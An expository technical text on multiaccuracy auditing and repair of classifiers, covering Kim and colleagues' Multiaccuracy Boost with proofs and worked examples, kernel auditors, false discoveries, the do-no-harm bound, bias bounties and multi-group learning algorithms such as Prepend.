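In the first round of auditing, the three faces with the largest values were all women, some Black and some white. The faces with values near zero were men in suits, and Kim and colleagues infer that the classifier may have treated a suit as strong evidence that the person was a man. After one correction, they audited again, and the faces with the largest values were all darker-skinned women.

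The two rounds fit the classifier's known error rates, which were much higher for women than for men and highest for darker-skinned women. But a handful of pictures is weak evidence for the method. Three faces drawn at random from this test set would all be women about 9% of the time, and all darker-skinned women about 1% of the time. The idea about suits is a guess from looking at pictures, though comparing men with and without suits could test it. The face auditor's target also partly follows the true label, so a large value of h does not always mean a large mistake.

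Other tools describe in words the groups a model serves badly. *Slice discovery* methods search for subsets of the data, called "slices", on which a model does badly. Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu, Maya Varma and colleagues published in 2022, represents images with a network trained on both pictures and text. It clusters images that have similar representations and on which the model makes similar errors, then finds the phrases closest to each cluster. Later tools use language models to propose the descriptions.

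A phrase such as "women with short hair" is more useful to a developer than a list of weights, because the developer can use it to decide which photographs to collect and can check it against new ones. But the phrase doesn't specify how to correct the model's scores. The auditor's h gives every input a signed number, which determines whether to raise or lower that input's score, and its test value measures how much of the error h explains. A developer could use both by ranking the images with h and then describing those at the top.

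### A kernel auditor

*Kernel Multiaccuracy* (Long, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposed an auditor that needs no search. A *kernel* is a formula for how similar two inputs are. For example, it might give 1 for identical inputs and fall towards 0 as they become more different. To audit a new person, the method averages the residuals of everyone in the audit set, weighted by their similarity to that person. If the model scored similar people too high, h is positive.

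Up to a scaling factor, this average is the best test in the very large class of functions of limited size that can be built by adding up kernels. The test value of any function in the class is its inner product (a measure of alignment) with the weighted average of residuals, so the function that points in the same direction as that average has the largest value. This does not conflict with the hardness results, because the limit on size favours smooth functions, which treat similar people similarly, while a pseudorandom pattern changes abruptly from one person to the next.

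On an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents, h had a correlation of 0.83 with a simple classifier's errors on new points. Long and colleagues then used h to correct models on eight census data sets in a single step, choosing the step size on data not used to fit h. In most cases the corrected models had a lower multiaccuracy error than those from two iterative methods, or about the same, and they ranked people about as accurately as before. One of those methods, MCBoost, implements Kim and colleagues' approach. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours their kernel method, because they measured the error with the same class of kernel functions that the method corrects. The method's groups are also harder to describe than a tree's, since h depends on similarity to every person in the audit set.

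### False discoveries

An auditor that searches widely through a small audit set will find patterns that are due to chance. Suppose 855 people have 60 yes-or-no features each, and a model has no bias in any group. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average residual in a group of 43 people has a standard error of about 0.06. Among 7.8 million independent groups of this size, the largest average residual would be about five standard errors, or 0.3, by chance alone. Real groups overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat. A true bias of 0.2 in one of these groups is more than three standard errors, so it would be convincing if somebody had named the group in advance, but a search through all the groups could not distinguish it from chance.

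Regression has the same problem. Suppose an encoder turns each face into 100 numbers, and the residuals are pure noise with a mean square of 0.1, roughly what a confident model with 10% error would have. An ordinary linear regression on 855 faces then returns an h whose test value on those faces is 0.1 × 100/855, or about 0.012, on average. This exceeds a threshold of α = 0.01, so the model fails an audit it should pass. On new faces, the average test value of h would be zero. Ridge regression's penalty reduces the false signal but does not remove it.

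The remedy is to fit h on one part of the audit set and compute its test value on another. Only one function is evaluated on the second part, so chance is far less likely to inflate the result. Kim and colleagues' published algorithm takes a new sample in each round but uses it both to fit h and to compute the test value. Their theory allows for this by assuming the sample is large enough to estimate every test in the class accurately at once. MCBoost, as Long and colleagues describe it, keeps separate examples for the check.

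Using new samples for every round also requires a lot of data. The income experiment had 3,017 audit examples and took 50 rounds, so splitting the examples evenly would leave about 60 people per round to fit a tree with up to 32 leaves. Kim and colleagues say that someone repairing a model with little data can put all the examples in one batch and add noise to limit overfitting.

For a fixed list of groups, the same sample can be reused in every round if it is large enough to estimate E[c(x) · y(x)] for every group, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues observe. This is because the test value of c is E[c(x) · f(x)] − E[c(x) · y(x)], where the first term needs no labels and the second does not change when the model does. In multicalibration, the sets to check depend on the model's current scores, so each correction requires new estimates from the same data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues handle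 this by adding noise to the estimates and revealing an average only when the model's current guess is clearly wrong.

Kim and colleagues found in their experiments that the corrections lowered overall error on separate test data, which corrections based only on noise would not do. They warn that an auditor with a rich enough class will eventually start to fit noise, so the repairer has to limit both the class and the number of rounds.

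## The boosting algorithm step by step

Multiaccuracy Boost alternates between auditing a model and correcting it. Each correction lowers a person's score if the auditor's function h is positive for them and raises it if h is negative. The algorithm stops when an audit finds no test value above the tolerance α.

### One round

Before the first round, the repairer divides all inputs into two sets according to the initial model's decision. X₀ contains the inputs with f₀(x) ≤ 1/2, and X₁ contains the rest. This division requires only queries to f₀, and it stays the same even after corrections move some scores across 1/2.

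The corrections adjust the score's *odds*, which are the score divided by one minus the score. A score of 0.2 has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a score of 0.5 has odds of 1. The repairer chooses a *step size* η (eta), a positive number that controls the size of each correction.

```
X0 = inputs with f0(x) <= 1/2
X1 = inputs with f0(x) >  1/2
f  = f0
repeat:
    draw a new labelled sample D
    for each set S among {everyone, X0, X1}:
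        h_S = auditor's prediction of f(x) - y(x) on S, and 0 outside S
        v_S = average over D of h_S(x) * (f(x) - y(x))
    choose the set S with the largest v_S
    if v_S <= alpha:
        return f
    for every x in S:
        odds = f(x) / (1 - f(x)) * exp(-eta * h_S(x))
        f(x) = odds / (1 + odds)
```

Kim and colleagues write in their pseudocode that the new score is "proportional to" exp(−ηh(x)) times the old one. Their proof shows that the factor multiplies the odds, since multiplying the score itself could push it above 1.

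The repaired model consists of f₀ and a list of corrections. To score a new person, the client queries f₀ once, notes which half the person is in, and applies each stored correction that covers that half. With 50 rounds and trees of up to 32 leaves, the corrections consist of at most 1,600 values and the tree splits that determine which value applies.

Kim and colleagues audit the halves separately because a model's false positives and false negatives may have different causes, even if each cause is simple. The split also stops some mistakes from cancelling. IBM's service passed the test for darker-skinned people at α = 0.05 because its mistakes on women and men partly cancelled. Within X₁, the people the service classified as men, only women are misclassified, so the same test gives a value of 0.074 and the service fails. With graded scores, some cancelling remains because a correct decision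 can also have a residual. For example, a man with a score of 0.9 has a residual of −0.1.

### Gradient boosting from a different starting point

The *log-odds* of a score are the natural logarithm of its odds. They are 0 for a score of 0.5, −1.39 for 0.2 and 1.39 for 0.8. Multiplying the odds by exp(−ηh(x)) subtracts ηh(x) from the log-odds, so after any number of rounds

log-odds of f(x) = log-odds of f₀(x) − η × (sum of h(x) over the rounds whose correction covered x).

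Correcting scores on the log-odds scale keeps them between 0 and 1, and a given step moves uncertain scores more than confident ones. Subtracting 0.6 from the log-odds lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.35, but a score of 0.99 only to 0.98.

The update can't move a score of exactly 0 or 1, because its odds are zero or infinite. A client whose service returns only labels must therefore replace them with less extreme scores, such as 0.05 and 0.95, before starting. Very confident mistakes are also slow to correct. A score of 0.001 has log-odds of −6.9, and h is never larger than 1 in size, so changing the decision takes at least seven rounds with η = 1.

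The log-odds also connect the algorithm to gradient descent. *Cross-entropy*, or logistic loss, is a standard measure of how badly a score fits a label, equal to −log f(x) for a person with label 1 and −log(1 − f(x)) for a person with label 0. A model that gives everyone a score of 1/2 has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and a perfect model has 0. If the log-odds of a score increase slightly, the cross-entropy changes at a rate of f(x) − y(x), which is the residual. An auditor that predicts the residual therefore estimates the slope of the loss, and subtracting a multiple of its prediction from the log-odds is an approximate gradient descent step.

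*Boosting* means building a strong model by adding up many simple ones. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, described a general version called gradient boosting. It starts from a constant prediction, computes the slope of the loss at every training example, fits a simple function such as a small tree to the negative slopes, and adds a multiple of that function to the model. For yes-or-no labels, Friedman's version fits the simple function to twice the difference between the label and the predicted probability. The auditor fits the same difference without the factor of 2 and with the opposite sign. Multiaccuracy Boost is therefore gradient boosting on logistic loss that starts from the log-odds of f₀ instead of a constant.

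Starting from f₀ matters because the audit set is small. Kim and colleagues point out that ordinary boosting uses expressive functions to learn the labels directly, whereas a repairer with little data has to use simple functions and rely on f₀ for most of the accuracy.

Three other features distinguish their algorithm from Friedman's:

- *The split.* Ordinary gradient boosting fits each new function to all the training examples together.
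- *The stopping test.* Friedman's algorithm runs for a number of rounds fixed in advance. Multiaccuracy Boost stops when the model passes an audit, so stopping certifies that this auditor can find no remaining test value above α. The certificate covers a whole class C only if the auditor can reliably learn that class.
- *New data.* Friedman's algorithm uses the same training examples in every round, while the theory of Multiaccuracy Boost assumes a new sample each time.

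### A worked example

Suppose a model gives every member of a group a score of 0.2, but 80% of them have label 1. Every score rounds to 0, so the group error is 80%. The auditor identifies the group exactly and returns the group's average residual as h, and the step size is 1. In the first round, h is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × exp(0.6) = 0.456, so the score becomes 0.456/1.456 = 0.313.

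| Round | Score before | h | Odds multiplied by | Score after | Cross-entropy in the group after | Group error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | −0.600 | 1.822 | 0.313 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.313 | −0.487 | 1.628 | 0.426 | 0.79 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.426 | −0.374 | 1.454 | 0.519 | 0.67 | 20% |

The cross-entropy starts at 1.33 and falls in every round, but the group error doesn't change until round three, when the score passes 1/2 and the decisions for all members flip together. The remaining 20% error comes from the members with label 0, whom the model classified correctly before the flip. A later round can separate them from the other members only if some feature distinguishes them.

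The group still has a large bias after round three, because its average score is 0.519 while 80% of its members have label 1. But if the group makes up 10% of the population and everyone else's scores are right on average, the next audit returns h = −0.281, with a test value of 0.1 × 0.281² = 0.008. At α = 0.01, the algorithm would stop too early.

Rescaling h so that its largest weight is 1 fixes this. The auditor then returns −1 for members in every round, and the scores become 0.405, 0.649 and 0.834. After the third correction, the bias is 0.034 and the test value is 0.0034, so the algorithm stops with a model that meets the tolerance for this group.

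### Why the algorithm must stop

Kim and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually stops. Each correction lowers the population average of the cross-entropy by at least a fixed amount, and that average can't fall below zero.

1. For a single person with odds q, the cross-entropy is log(1 + q) − y log q. Multiplying the odds by exp(−ηh) lowers it by −ηhy − log(1 − f + f · exp(−ηh)), where f is the old score.
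2. If ηh is at most 1 in size, exp(−ηh) is at most 1 − ηh + η²h². Also, −log(1 − u) is at least u for any u below 1. Together these show that the cross-entropy falls by at least ηh(f − y) − η²h².
3. The average of h(f − y) over the population is the test value of h, and h² is at most 1. The average cross-entropy therefore falls by at least η × (test value) − η².
4. The repairer only has an estimate of the test value from a sample. Suppose the estimate is accurate to within α/4, and the repairer makes a correction only if it is at least 3α/4. The true test value is then at least α/2.
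5. With η = α/4, the cross-entropy falls by at least (α/4)(α/2) − (α/4)² = α²/16 in every round.

If the initial cross-entropy is ℓ₀, the algorithm makes at most 16ℓ₀/α² corrections. When it stops, the estimate is below 3α/4, so the true test value is below α. The published pseudocode compares the estimate with α instead of 3α/4, so the true value could be as high as 1.25α.

The proof uses only the size of h and its test value. The limit on the number of rounds therefore holds for any auditor, even a poor one that misses most of the groups in its class and so stops too early.

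Each round lowers the cross-entropy, but not necessarily the number of wrong decisions. The conference abstract's claim that the algorithm "improves overall accuracy at each step" is stronger than what the proof establishes. In the worked example, two rounds changed no decisions, and the earlier proxy-group example showed that a correction can lower the average bias while creating new mistakes.

### Why the experiments took so few rounds

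With an initial cross-entropy of 0.5 and α = 0.05, the limit is 16 × 0.5/0.0025 = 3,200 rounds. In the experiments, Kim and colleagues needed 5 rounds on the *Gender Shades* portraits, 7 on the LFW+a photographs and 50 on the income data.

One reason for the gap is that the proof uses very small steps. At α = 0.05, the step size η is 0.0125, and moving a score from 0.001 to 1/2 would take more than 550 rounds. For the income data, Kim and colleagues used η = 1. At that size, step 3 guarantees nothing, because the test value is never larger than 1. However, a sharper calculation shows that η = 1 is safe for a regression tree.

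The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the log-odds is f − y, and the second derivative is f(1 − f), which is at most 1/4. Subtracting ηh from the log-odds therefore lowers the cross-entropy by at least ηh(f − y) − η²h²/8, so the penalty for a large step is an eighth of the one in the proof. In a regression tree, h is the average residual in each leaf, so the average of h(f − y) equals the average of h². With η = 1, the average cross-entropy then falls by at least 7/8 of the average of h². In the first round of the worked example, the guaranteed fall in the group is 0.315, and the actual fall is 0.328.

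For such an auditor, every round with a test value above α lowers the cross-entropy by more than 7α/8. Starting from a cross-entropy of 0.5 with α = 0.05, the algorithm can make at most 11 corrections. This calculation ignores sampling error and applies the stopping test to h without rescaling, which makes the test easier to pass. Even so, it shows that an algorithm taking large steps along the average residual should need a few dozen rounds.

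Some of the initial cross-entropy may also be impossible to remove. If 80% of a group have label 1 and no feature distinguishes them from the other 20%, the best score for everyone in the group is 0.8, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.50. In the worked example, the initial cross-entropy is 1.33, so corrections could remove at most 0.83.

### How many labelled examples are needed

Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, Kim and colleagues show that the algorithm needs at most

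T × (d + log(1/δ))/α²

labelled examples in total. T is the number of rounds, δ (delta) is the acceptable probability of failure, and d measures the size of the class. For a finite class, d can be the logarithm of the number of tests. Since the limit on T grows in proportion to 1/α², the total grows in proportion to 1/α⁴.

For the 7.8 million groups that a combination of four features can define, d is 15.9. At α = 0.05, one round requires about 15.9/0.0025, or 6,400 examples, and 3,200 rounds require about 20 million. The audit sets in the experiments had between 855 and 4,000 examples, so this theory gives no guarantee for them. Kim and colleagues say they did not try to find the best bound.

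*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) proves a lower limit on the data needed for multiaccuracy alone. With n labelled examples, no method can guarantee a largest test value below a constant times √(d/n) for every population. Here d is the *VC dimension* of a class of yes-or-no tests, which is the largest number of inputs on which the tests can produce every possible pattern of answers. The number of examples must therefore grow at least in proportion to d/α². Halving the tolerance α requires four times as much data by this limit, but sixteen times as much by Kim and colleagues' formula.

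Other algorithms match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, describe a standard one that goes through the labelled examples in order. For each example, it builds a scoring rule from the previous ones and scores the new input before receiving its label. With N examples and a finite list of tests, the average value of every test over this sequence is at most a constant times √(log(2 × number of tests)/N).

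Lu and colleagues turn the sequence into a single model by choosing one of the saved rules at random for each new person. For multiaccuracy alone, the tests depend only on the input and not on the score, so averaging the rules works equally well. Averaging also gives identical people identical scores. But this procedure builds a new model from the labelled examples without using f₀. Someone with 855 photographs and a good face classifier would discard most of what the classifier has learned.

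If the list of groups is fixed and unlabelled inputs are plentiful, the boosting algorithm can also reuse a single sample, so that it needs only about d/α² labelled examples.

Stricter conditions require more examples. With a moderate number of tests, the number of examples needed grows as 1/α^2.5 for calibrated multiaccuracy, as Lu and colleagues showed, and as 1/α³ for multicalibration, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026).

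### Fitting the derivative for faster progress

The face auditor's target, 1/(1 − f(x) − y(x)), is the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score f(x), not the score's log-odds. Kim and colleagues proved that with an idealised version of this auditor, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

The number of rounds grows more slowly because each round removes a share of the remaining cross-entropy instead of a fixed amount. If h is close enough to the derivative, its test value is at least a quarter of the current cross-entropy ℓ. The auditor also limits the average of h² to L × ℓ, where L is a number the repairer chooses. By the earlier proof, these two bounds mean that a round lowers the cross-entropy by at least (η/4 − η²L) × ℓ, which is ℓ/(64L) when η = 1/(8L). The cross-entropy therefore falls to α within about 64L × log(ℓ₀/α) rounds. With L = 2,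 lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05 takes at most 295 rounds, compared with 3,200 for the basic version.

"Close enough" is a strict condition. The function h must approximate the derivative with a mean squared error of at most ε/2 times the average of the squared derivative, where ε (epsilon) is the squared cosine of the angle between the derivative and the residual. Since ε is at most 1, h must account for at least half of the derivative's mean square. When the model is nearly right about everyone, the derivative is almost the same as the label pattern, so a yes-or-no test must be correct about 85% of the time to account for half of it.

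The condition also restricts L. Since the derivative is at least 1 in size everywhere, any acceptable h has a mean square of at least (1 − √½)², or 0.086. The limit L × ℓ must be at least this large until ℓ has fallen to α, so L must be at least 0.086/α. That is less than 2 for α = 0.05 but about 17 for α = 0.005, where the maximum number of rounds rises to roughly 5,000. The basic version's maximum for the same α is 320,000, so the variant is still much faster, but its number of rounds is logarithmic only while L stays fixed.

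If the auditor can't approximate the derivative well enough, it returns h = 0. The test value is then 0, which is below α, so the algorithm stops and returns the current model. The algorithm also stops this way when the average cross-entropy has fallen to α. In that case the model passes every possible test at that tolerance, because a person's residual is never larger in size than their cross-entropy. When the algorithm stops because of a poor approximation, there is no such guarantee, and the model may still have large biases that an ordinary audit would find.

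On data such as income records, where people with the same features can have different outcomes, the cross-entropy may never get near α. In a group like the one in the worked example, it can't fall below 0.50. The idealised algorithm would then have to end with a failed approximation. Anyone using this variant should therefore finish by auditing the plain residual on new examples, which restores the certificate if the model passes and gives a direction for further corrections if it fails.

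### Where the algorithm came from

The form of the update comes from Friedman's gradient boosting, but the idea of correcting a function until no test in a class can distinguish it from its target comes from complexity theory. In *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009) proved that, given a collection of tests and any function g with values between 0 and 1, there is a simple function h for which the product of h − g and each test has an average of at most ε in absolute value. If g is the true label, this bound is the definition of multiaccuracy.

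A function is "simple" here if it can be built from the tests with a limited number of sums, products, thresholds and multiplications by constants. One of the two proofs by Trevisan and colleagues resembles boosting and needs a number of operations proportional to 1/ε², as does the number of rounds in Multiaccuracy Boost. The theorem applies even if g is far too complicated to compute. The simple function may then be wrong about many inputs, but the tests can't distinguish the inputs where it is too high from those where it is too low. They used the result to approximate large graphs and to study problems that are hard to solve on average, and did not have to learn g from a small sample.

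In a 2018 conference paper, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues applied the idea to predictions about people. Casacuberta and colleagues describe their multiaccuracy algorithm as building the predictor by repeatedly calling a weak agnostic learner. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also showed how to post-process an existing model to make it multicalibrated, using squared error to measure the improvement. Kim and colleagues adapted this approach to yes-or-no classification and added the split at 1/2, which limits how much corrections can harm groups the initial model already served well.

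## Do no harm: how far well-served groups are protected

A correction meant for one group can also change the scores of people outside it, so it may create mistakes in a group that the initial model served well. Kim and colleagues proved that this damage is limited, a guarantee they call the "do-no-harm" property.

### The theorem

Suppose that a group S has a mass of at least γ, and that the auditor checks two tests for it within each half, X₀ and X₁. One gives weight 1 to members and 0 to everyone else, and the other is its negative. Let β (beta) be any number for which α is at most β × γ. Then the repaired model f satisfies

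group error of f on S ≤ 3 × (group error of f₀ on S) + 4β.

The smallest possible β is α/γ, which is also multiaccuracy's limit on the bias inside the group. For a group that makes up 10% of the population and has an initial error of 1%, a tolerance of α = 0.001 gives β = 0.01. The final error is then at most 3 × 1% + 4 × 1% = 7%.

The protection weakens quickly as the tolerance α grows. At α = 0.01, the bound on the same group's error is 43%. The bound also offers little protection to a group that the initial model served badly, because an initial error of 20% gives a bound of at least 60%, which is worse than random guessing.

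A tolerance of 0.001 is also hard to check with a small audit set. With 855 examples, the standard error of this group's test value is at least 0.001, even if the model is confident and wrong about only 1% of the members.

### The proof and the role of the split

The proof treats the two halves separately.

1. Let S₁ be the members of S to whom f₀ gave label 1, and let e₁ be the error of f₀ among them. Only a share e₁ of S₁ has true label 0.
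2. The repaired model passes the negative test within X₁. Its scores in S₁ are therefore too low by at most b on average, where b is α divided by the mass of S₁.
3. If the repaired model misclassifies a member of S₁ with label 1, that person's score is too low by at least 1/2. Members with label 0 can offset this, because their scores may be too high by as much as 1, but they make up only a share e₁ of S₁. Half the share of new mistakes is therefore at most e₁ + b, and the share itself is at most 2e₁ + 2b.
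4. The old mistakes of f₀ may all remain, which adds up to e₁. The total error in S₁ is at most 3e₁ + 2b.
5. The same argument with the signs reversed works for the members to whom f₀ gave label 0. In the average over both halves, weighted by size, the initial errors combine into the error of f₀ on S, and each half adds at most 2β.

Step 3 depends on the split because, without it, new mistakes in opposite directions could cancel, as they did in the earlier example of a group that passed its own test with every answer wrong. If f₀ is right about everyone, every member of the group in X₁ has label 1, so all the new mistakes there make the scores too low and cannot cancel.

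Any model that passes these tests satisfies the bound, whatever method produced it, because the proof doesn't use the algorithm's updates. The bound applies only to the group's error rate, so the repaired model may misclassify people whom f₀ classified correctly, even if the rate stays the same.

### Is the bound too pessimistic?

Kim and colleagues call the bound "very pessimistic" and say that stronger assumptions would improve it. Without such assumptions, the factor of 3 cannot be lowered. Suppose f₀ gives every member of a group a score of 1 and is wrong about 1% of them. Another model lowers the score to 1/2 for 2% of the members, all of whom have label 1, and keeps the other scores the same. The lowered scores round to 0, so this model is wrong about 3% of the group. Its average residual is 1% × 1 − 2% × 1/2 = 0, and it passes the group's tests at any tolerance.

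Any optimism therefore has to rest on how the algorithm behaves. In the preprint, Kim and colleagues wrote that they expected no increase in error, in theory or in practice, because every update must substantially lower the average cross-entropy of the people it covers. But each update covers everyone, or everyone in X₀ or X₁, and the average over a set that large can fall while a smaller group inside it does worse, as the non-members did in the earlier proxy-group example.

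It is easy to confuse three claims here:

- *The average loss falls in every round.* Kim and colleagues proved this for cross-entropy over the whole population, given small steps and accurate estimates of the test values.
- *No audited group gets much worse.* They proved this too, with "much" defined by the factor of 3 and the added 4β.
- *No group gets worse.* They did not prove this, and one of their own experiments contradicts it.

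In that experiment, which used the LFW+a photographs, the error for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%, while the error for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%. That is about 136 more mistakes on men and 171 fewer on women among the 6,880 test faces. Men's error more than quadrupled, though as a side effect rather than through deliberate levelling down. The theorem's formula would allow this increase at any tolerance above about 0.002, because of the 4β term.

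The theorem may not cover this case, because the group "men" consists of everyone with one of the two labels. An auditor that could identify this group exactly could already classify every face correctly. A group defined by age or skin colour does not have this problem, but the auditor must still be able to identify it from the features. Kim and colleagues left both the LFW+a results and the prediction of no increase out of the conference version.

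### Bias bounties

A stricter approach is to test every proposed change on separate data and reject it unless it helps. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, modeled such a scheme on bug bounties, in which software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Anyone may submit a pair (g, h), where g is a rule that defines a group and h is a model that does better on that group than the current model.

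The submission includes a rule defining the group because the organiser can apply a rule to new people, whereas a list of badly classified people could be a hand-picked set of unlucky cases. It includes a better model to show that improvement is possible, since a group such as "blurry photographs" may have a high error that nobody can reduce.

The organiser uses held-out data to measure each submission's *gain*, which is the group's share of the population times the reduction in its error. If a group makes up 10% of the population and h lowers its error from 30% to 20%, the gain is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Using h for this group lowers the overall error by the same amount. The algorithm's one parameter, ε (epsilon), is the smallest gain it accepts.

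```
f = f0
for each submission (g, h):
    if the held-out gain of h over f on g is below 0.75 * epsilon:
        reject the submission
    else:
        f = "use h for members of g, and the old f for everyone else"
        while some earlier version v beats f on some earlier group k
              by a held-out gain of at least 0.75 * epsilon:
            f = "use v for members of k, and the old f for everyone else"
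        save f as a new version
```

The resulting model is a *decision list*. It checks the groups from newest to oldest and uses the model attached to the first group that contains the person. If no group does, it uses f₀.

The inner loop repairs damage to earlier groups. If the organiser accepts a better model for young people and later a better one for women, young women switch to the women's model, which may be worse for them. The algorithm then adds an entry that sends young people back to an earlier version of the list. This entry is a pointer, so the list does not store a second copy of the earlier version.

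With a large enough held-out set, every accepted change reduces the true overall error by at least ε/2 with high probability. Since the error cannot fall below zero, the algorithm accepts at most 2/ε changes, including the repairs. At ε = 0.01 the limit is 200, or 40 if the initial error is 20%.

People who submit many pairs could gradually learn the quirks of the held-out data. The algorithm limits this by revealing only whether it accepts each submission. Because it can accept at most 2/ε submissions, few sequences of answers are possible, and the held-out set only has to be large enough to give accurate estimates under all of them. For U checks and a failure probability of δ, Globus-Harris and colleagues require 65 × ln(2U/δ)/ε³ held-out examples. This number depends little on U and not at all on how complicated the submissions are, but it grows quickly as ε shrinks. With 1,000 checks,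 ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it is about 5.5 million, while their largest experiment had about 39,000 held-out people.

### Which groups a bounty protects

For every group already in the list, the current error exceeds the lowest error of any earlier version, including f₀, by at most ε divided by the group's mass. If a group in the list has a mass of 0.1 and an initial error of 1%, and ε is 0.001, its error stays at or below 2%. The do-no-harm theorem gives an upper bound of 7% for the same group at α = 0.001.

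However, a group enters the list only when somebody improves the model's predictions for it. At ε = 0.01, even a perfect model for this group would gain only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the organiser would reject it. The groups that f₀ serves best may therefore never receive this protection, whereas Kim and colleagues' theorem covers any group the auditor checks, including those that need no repair. An organiser who knew which groups to protect could include them in the repair step from the start, and the limit of 2/ε changes would still hold.

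Globus-Harris and colleagues observed this kind of harm when they tested the algorithm on US census data. They started from a deliberately crude model and added decision trees for 11 demographic groups one at a time. In a task about income in Oregon, the error for Native American and Pacific Islander residents rose markedly when the trees for young and middle-aged people were added, before the Native group had its own tree. Once a group had its own tree, its measured error didn't rise, but this is partly true by construction because the algorithm used the same held-out data to decide which changes to accept.

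The order of submissions also mattered. For a New York employment task, Globus-Harris and colleagues ran the algorithm with the same groups in two orders. The final overall errors differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the errors for Black residents differed by 6.5 points. The organiser's check accepted the trees for men and for women in one order and rejected both in the other.

### The trial event

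In spring 2022, Globus-Harris and colleagues held a bounty event with 83 students in an undergraduate class at the University of Pennsylvania. The students formed 36 teams, and each team worked on its own copy of a model for one of two census tasks. They could search for groups by any method. Nearly all of the most successful teams combined human judgement with automated searches, and they reduced errors more than teams that relied on algorithms alone.

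One of the best teams made 15 accepted changes and lowered its model's overall error from 28.0% to 16.7%. The first two changes, one for men and one for women, had already lowered it to 17.0%. Those two groups include everyone in the data, so the initial model no longer made any predictions. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing a weak model rather than from finding neglected groups.

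The other 13 changes lowered the error by only 0.3 points in total. Some applied to narrow groups such as estate agents or retail supervisors. The last group was not described by the data's features, because the team found it with a classifier trained to find the model's remaining mistakes. The group contained 0.09% of people, and the change lowered their error from 56% to 32%.

Some of these late gains may be due to chance. The change for accountants who worked 40 hours a week gained about 0.00007, which would be fewer than three people in a held-out set of 40,000. The event also lacked the safeguard against overfitting, because the students saw the held-out error for every attempt, including rejected ones.

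This kind of bounty can only fix failures that show up in the held-out data. If the data lacks typical members of a group, or the features that would predict their outcomes, no one can show that a submission improves the model. Submitters also need enough data to train a better model for their group, and 43 photographs would be too few.

### Multi-group learning

A bounty relies on somebody noticing a group. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, studied the case where a developer lists the groups in advance and chooses a *benchmark class*, a collection of models to compete with. The goal is a single model that, in every listed group of mass at least γ, has error at most ε above that of the best benchmark model for that group.

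Matching the performance of each group's best model is easy if the groups don't overlap, because the developer can use each model for its own group. If the groups overlap, their best models may disagree about people who belong to more than one. For ordinary classification error, a single model that matches them all always exists, since a model that makes the best possible prediction for each person is also best for every group. Some other measures of error don't guarantee such a model. Rothblum and Yona cite a counterexample by Blum and Lykouris that uses a combination of the false positive and false negative rates. Under such a measure, the same mistake can count for more in one group than in another, because its weight depends on how many members of the group have each label.

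The goal also includes a form of do-no-harm. If the developer puts f₀ in the benchmark class, the final model's error in each listed group can exceed f₀'s by at most ε, without the factor of 3.

Rothblum and Yona warn that the guarantee depends on who chooses the groups and the benchmark. A developer who wanted to discriminate could remove the features that identify a group, or choose a benchmark class that contains only bad models for it. The number of examples Rothblum and Yona's method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups and benchmark models, but it rises steeply as ε shrinks. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, calculated that it grows in proportion to 1/ε⁸.

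Tosh and Hsu proposed a simpler algorithm called Prepend. It checks every pairing of a listed group with a benchmark model, finds the pair where the benchmark most outperforms the current model on that group, and adds that pair to the front of a decision list. It repeats this until no pair offers a large enough improvement. Globus-Harris and colleagues independently developed the same update, without the repair step, and describe the two algorithms as equivalent.

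Prepend has to measure the errors again after each change because the size of each group and each model's error on it don't determine the right order of the list. Tosh and Hsu constructed two populations in which all these numbers are the same, but any list that works for one has an excess error of at least 12.5 percentage points on some group in the other.

| | Multiaccuracy Boost | Bias bounty | Prepend |
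|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with a guarantee | Those the auditor checks | Those with an accepted submission | Those listed in advance |
| Limit on a group's final error | 3 × initial error + 4α/γ | Lowest error of any earlier version + ε/γ | Lowest error of any benchmark model + ε |
| Source of better predictions | The auditor's corrections | Models that people submit | The benchmark class |
| Labelled examples grow in proportion to | 1/α⁴ | 1/ε³ | 1/(ε³γ²) |

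The last row leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For the bounty, it counts only the held-out examples, not those people use to train their submissions.

Multiaccuracy alone does not achieve the goal of multi-group learning. Tosh and Hsu considered tests that each combine a group with a benchmark model. For these tests, Proposition 1 implies that a multiaccurate model's error in a group is at most four times the best benchmark error, plus 2α/γ. This bound is no better than guessing once the best benchmark error reaches 12.5%. They also proved that the factor of four cannot be reduced below two, which is the ratio in the earlier example with four types of people.

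### Reducing the amount of data

Tosh and Hsu's other main algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to 1/(ε²γ). For an excess error ε of 0.05 in groups with a mass γ of 0.1, that is a 200th of what Prepend needs, constants aside. The algorithm treats each pair of a group and a benchmark model as an "expert" that predicts only for members of its group, and it gives more weight to experts that have done well. It has to keep a weight for every pair, which is impractical for millions of groups. It also makes its final predictions partly at random, so two people with identical records may get different predictions.

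Several papers from 2026 reduce the data requirement further or remove some of these drawbacks. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) modifies Prepend so that it needs fewer examples. Others assume that for every group, some benchmark model is right about all the group's members, which is more plausible for clear photographs than for predictions of income. According to *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026), Prepend needs about 1/ε² examples in this case, although about 1/ε can be enough. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) proves that the error can fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples, provided that whoever picks the group for the final evaluation has not seen the sample.

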